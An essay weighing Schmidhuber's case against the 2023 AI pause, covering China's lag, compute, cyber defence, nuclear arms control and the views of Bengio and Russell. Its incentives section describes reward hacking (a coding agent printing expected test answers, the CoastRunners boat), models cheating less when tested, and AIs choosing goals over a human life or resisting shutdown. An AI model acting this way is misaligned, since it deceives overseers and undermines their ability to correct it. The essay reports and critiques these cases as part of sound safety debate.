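In the spring of 2023 most specialists thought the United States was ahead of China in AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published that June, that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about one and a half to two years after its release. The same month he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years, perhaps more. According to a summary by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown University, the three thought fears of losing the lead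 through regulation were overblown. On these estimates, a six-month pause would have left the Americans at least a year ahead.

The estimates soon looked too high. In November 2023, *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, by L-Squared and Zhang, compared three Chinese models with GPT-4 on office tasks such as editing English and summarising long documents. They found that Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was not far behind GPT-4, which was then eight months old. They called their method "far from rigorous", and GPT-4 was clearly better at editing. But Epoch AI later found a similar gap using benchmark scores. Since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. A six-month pause would have used up most of the average gap and exceeded the smallest. FLI's claim was reasonable given what specialists believed at the time, but it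 had less margin than they thought.

By December 2026 there was no margin left on some measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best models whose weights anyone can download, the strongest of which are Chinese, and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because its score had not improved in that time. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot kept up its pace during a six-month American pause, it would catch up about halfway through.

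The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

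The trend may not continue. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months as America restricts chip exports and tries to stop rivals from copying its models.

### Why catching up is easier than taking the lead

All these figures measure how long a follower takes to match an existing model. Schmidhuber's argument depends on how long a rival would take to overtake a leader that had paused, and there are several reasons to think this would take longer.

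Laboratories finish models before they release them, so their best models are ahead of the public ones. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but a leader that paused training would at least keep the models it had already built.

A rival also needs enough computing power to train a model better than any in existence. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The site has about 7% of the capacity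 of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for a month would take the Chinese site 14 months, and Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China could spread a training run over several sites, so the national totals are a better guide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. During a pause in training, the leader would keep its chips and could install more. It could also continue research and test the results at full scale when the pause ended.

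Followers also learn from leaders by reading their papers and through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who coasts in the slipstream of the riders in front and would probably slow down if they did. During a pause, a follower could still copy the models already on sale and nearly catch up. To go further, it would have to make its own advances, with fewer chips. Early in 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He presumably assumed that the American companies would not stop.

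For these reasons, a six-month pause would harm the leader much less than the three-month gap suggests, but the reasons weaken as a pause gets longer. A rival that has caught up can buy or make more chips and learn to progress without a leader to follow, and one that steals the leader's weights doesn't have to catch up. If a pause lasted several years, Schmidhuber's Great Power A would have good reason to worry about a rival that had not stopped.

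A company that pauses alone has to worry about rivals much sooner than a country does. Mantell and Stewart report that on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI had found earlier that year that a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind. A company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its place to a domestic rival with comparable resources, which could continue its work openly. If a government stopped every company on its territory, only foreign rivals would remain a threat. The advantage claim is therefore strongest against a voluntary pause by one company, and much weaker against the government moratorium that Schmidhuber used it to oppose.

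## Whether the dangers justify stopping

Schmidhuber's first reason for thinking the dangers too small to justify a pause was that 95% of AI research aims to make lives longer, healthier and easier. In Kreye's interview *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, he gave good examples: his team's neural network won a cancer-detection contest in 2012, similar networks now detect diabetes, and others help to design membranes that turn sea water into fresh water. None of this work needed a language model stronger than GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected it. Bengio himself wanted governments to spend more on AI for health and climate research.

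The percentage also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining work could be. Most work in microbiology is harmless too, but a laboratory can't decide from that how carefully to store smallpox. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the harm could be so large.

Delay also does harm, which can be roughly compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose frontier AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, and a six-month pause delayed this by the full six months. About 1.5 million more people would die, or roughly one in 5,500 of those now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive should still accept the pause if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Schmidhuber could answer that it would not lower the chance at all,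 and he might be right if the laboratories spent the six months waiting instead of working on safety.

### Using the same tools for defence

Schmidhuber also said that people can use bad actors' own tools against them. An example from software security partly supports this claim. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built to look for security flaws, had found one in SQLite, a database program that runs on most of the world's phones. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release.

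But here the defenders had the advantage of looking first. If criminals had run a similar search on a finished release, users might have learned of the flaw from the attacks. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then look for machines that have not installed the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Its makers had copied the method from a tool that the US National Security Agency wrote for its own use and lost control of.

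Software is also unusually easy to repair. If someone used AI to design a dangerous biological virus, defenders could use AI to design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Covid vaccines came remarkably fast, yet the first Western approval came almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Slowing down might help defenders. A given model can find only so many flaws in a program, and with enough time the program's owners can find and fix most of them. A stronger model can find flaws the earlier one missed, so attackers and defenders both have to search again. So Schmidhuber's point gives some reason to be calm about existing tools, but it is a weak argument for releasing new ones quickly.

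### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Schmidhuber said in June 2023 that nuclear weapons worried him far more than AI because they could end civilisation in two hours, according to the notes to *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*. His comparison is reasonable, since a nuclear war could start today and nobody has yet built an AI that could take over the world, but a greater danger elsewhere is not a reason to neglect the dangers of AI. A pause in training would not have hindered arms control, and the people who could decide whether to train a stronger model had very little influence over nuclear weapons.

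Some people also dispute the ranking. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Much of the difference comes from his view that some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war and rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery.

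Governments also acted to limit the danger of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers to nine, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Bengio cited nuclear regulation as a precedent in April 2023, writing that the world had succeeded in regulating these weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. But regulation took longer than this suggests. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only 24 years later, in 1970. A similar delay would be far too long if AI advances as fast as Bengio fears. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has since expired, in February 2026.

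### What commercial incentives reward

Schmidhuber next argued that companies make money by selling AI that is good for people. This incentive works well when customers can see a product's faults. For example, a translation app that gets everything wrong will soon lose its users.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) that training makes a machine better at whatever its developers can measure, which may differ from what people want. A system might learn to raise people's reported satisfaction without improving their lives. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by writing a good program or by writing one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and a customer who sees only that the tests passed will pay for either.

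OpenAI saw a simple case of such cheating in 2016, when it trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It rewarded the program for the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished the race. Anyone watching the screen could see what had gone wrong. Businesses have good reason to want agents that do not cheat, so the incentives Schmidhuber relies on do help, but much less when the cheating is hard to notice.

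Developers can test agents for cheating before selling them, and can compare models under the same conditions. The results are much less informative about how a model will behave elsewhere, because the rate of cheating depends on the scenarios the testers chose. Testers can also count only the cheating they notice, and a model may cheat less when it detects a test.

Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If a model does nothing wrong in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from taking over the world. The two are connected if an AI that pursues a high score would seize control of whatever determines the score, but counting how often models cheat in tests does not measure how likely that is.

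Schmidhuber's own statements give reason to doubt that the market will keep AI good for people, because what is good for the buyer may be bad for everyone else. He told Jazzyear in 2024 that there would be "enormous commercial pressure" to build machines that copy and improve themselves, because their owners would become very rich. He expects the descendants of these machines to leave the Earth and take over the galaxy. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from 2011, he wrote that once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs goals that partly conflicted with those of humans.

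### Machines with little interest in people

Schmidhuber does not find this future frightening, because he thinks machines far smarter than people will mostly leave them alone. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that AIs will at first be curious about life and civilisation, as scientists are, but will later care more about other AIs and emigrate into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He said people should fear those who share their goals and compete for the same things, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. When the interviewer asked whether humans might die out as the Neanderthals did, he said no, pointing out that people are much smarter than frogs but there are still lots of frogs.

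Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered the general argument in 2008. An AI need not hate you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In 2024 he also answered the argument that an AI would spare the Earth's sunlight because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky observed that you cannot expect Arnault to send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

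Yudkowsky's reply assumes that more resources would always help the AI achieve its goals, and that the AI is powerful enough to take those resources. Many of his critics reject one or both assumptions. Schmidhuber can't easily do so, because he expects AIs to set their own goals and spread wherever there are resources. In the 2011 interview he wrote that physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiplied and became dominant. The AIs would also have to start on Earth, where people already use the land, metals and energy that the first factories and rockets would need.

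AIs' curiosity about people would offer only limited protection. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would be very interested in people "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", which suggests that the interest will fade once they do. Curious AIs may also be satisfied with studying a few people. Frogs are not a reassuring example either, since about 41% of amphibian species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people wanted their land for other uses. Schmidhuber admitted in the same answer to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

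In a hostile summary of the Forbes interview of May 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who writes weekly surveys of AI news, called it "kind of a Lovecraftian horror", after H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters discover vast beings to whom humanity means nothing. He also mocked Schmidhuber for seeing no problem in the future he forecast. This is more ridicule than argument, but Schmidhuber's case does have a gap. His remarks about helpful research and good tools apply to AI that people use, and don't address the AI he forecasts, which no longer works for anybody.

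### The motives of the people who warn

Schmidhuber suspected that some of the letter-writers wanted attention, because stories of AI disaster attract more of it than documentaries about AI in healthcare. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley, made a similar charge after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. In Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), Jordan said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, and that they claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options.

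Jordan regards superintelligence as science fiction, so he needs to explain why intelligent people are afraid of it. Schmidhuber has expected superintelligence since the 1970s, so he needs a reason to think it will be safe, and other people's motives cannot give him one. Motives matter when someone asks to be believed without giving reasons, but they do not make an argument better or worse. The same is true of Schmidhuber's own stake in building AI.

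### Why Bengio and Russell wanted to slow down

In April 2023, Bengio thought it both dangerous and likely that people with bad intentions, or people who did not understand the consequences, would do harm with systems like GPT-4 and their successors. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 itself might turn against humanity. He would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, but AI progress had since accelerated, and competition after ChatGPT rewarded the less cautious companies. Laws and institutions take time to adapt. Societies had already accepted strict rules for aircraft, drugs, cars and chemicals, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently.

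Someone can accept Bengio's case for a pause without believing in superintelligence. He distanced himself from writers who put the far future first, and said harm to people alive today was more tangible. But his argument assumes governments would use the extra time, and six months is little time to write a law.

Bengio later became more worried about the AIs themselves. In an October 2025 interview that Fortune republished, he cited experiments in which an AI had to choose between preserving its goals and avoiding a person's death, and sometimes chose its goals. Researchers designed such scenarios to leave the AI few other options, so the results show that an AI can make this choice but not how often it would. Bengio wanted independent outsiders to examine the companies' safety methods, and he had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that does not pursue goals of its own.

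*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by January 2026 this research had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". Yet in November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that society was not ready for what was coming. These statements are consistent if he thinks a safer kind of AI is possible but companies may build the dangerous kind first. In that case extra time is more useful than it was in 2023, because researchers can use it to develop the safer kind.

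In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell wrote that engineers normally build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and then making it better at achieving it. He argued that people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will always leave something out, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever is missing. It will also resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving its objective. Making the machine smarter makes these problems worse. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask and to let people correct them. Nobody has yet shown how to build the strongest models that way.

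Russell was once nearly as relaxed as Schmidhuber. Handelsblatt (2026) quotes him as saying that when the first edition of his textbook appeared in the 1990s, he thought risky systems were very far off and researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers, with real guarantees, as they became visible. He began to change his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. By January 2026, he had changed from a technology optimist to someone who warns about losing control, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026).

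Schmidhuber conceded in June 2023 that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", but his opponents do not ask for proof. Even Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say they are not calling for provably safe AI, because a proof about a machine can always rest on a mistake about the world. The two sides disagree about who should have to produce evidence, and how much. FLI wanted developers to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas Schmidhuber would let them continue unless someone shows that the danger is large.

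He defended this in the Jazzyear interview by comparing AIs to children. He said that any baby might become a serial killer, but that people still have children, and a good upbringing makes that less likely. The comparison is weaker than it looks because children inherit human feelings, grow up among adults who are stronger than they are, and cannot copy themselves. Parents also have thousands of years of experience in raising children to draw on.

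### What he has said since

Schmidhuber's view has hardly changed since 2023. In the same July 2024 interview, he said that AI "currently" posed no new existential threats, though cheap drones had shown that armies could use it as a weapon. That November, in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he again described AIs spreading through space where humans could not follow, and still expected them to be fascinated by the civilisation that produced them. In January 2025, according to getAbstract's summary of his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he accepted that AI carries some existential risk but thought hydrogen bombs were the greater threat at present. He also expected many AIs with different goals to compete and cooperate, instead of one superintelligence ruling everything.

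In a July 2026 interview, summarised in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber argued that AIs already feel pain, fear and love, because they learn from reward and punishment much as animals do. This is in tension with his calm about AI's dangers, because an AI that learns to avoid whatever hurts it could learn to avoid the people who correct it or turn it off. Bengio and Russell have a similar worry.

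Schmidhuber was less reassuring in the 2011 interview than at any point in the dispute over the pause. He wrote that all attempts to ensure there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", and guessed that the risks of AI were less predictable than other existential risks. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months." His later assurances are also limited in time. They concern the dangers "that we see now" or those that exist "currently", while the pause letter was about systems that nobody had built yet.
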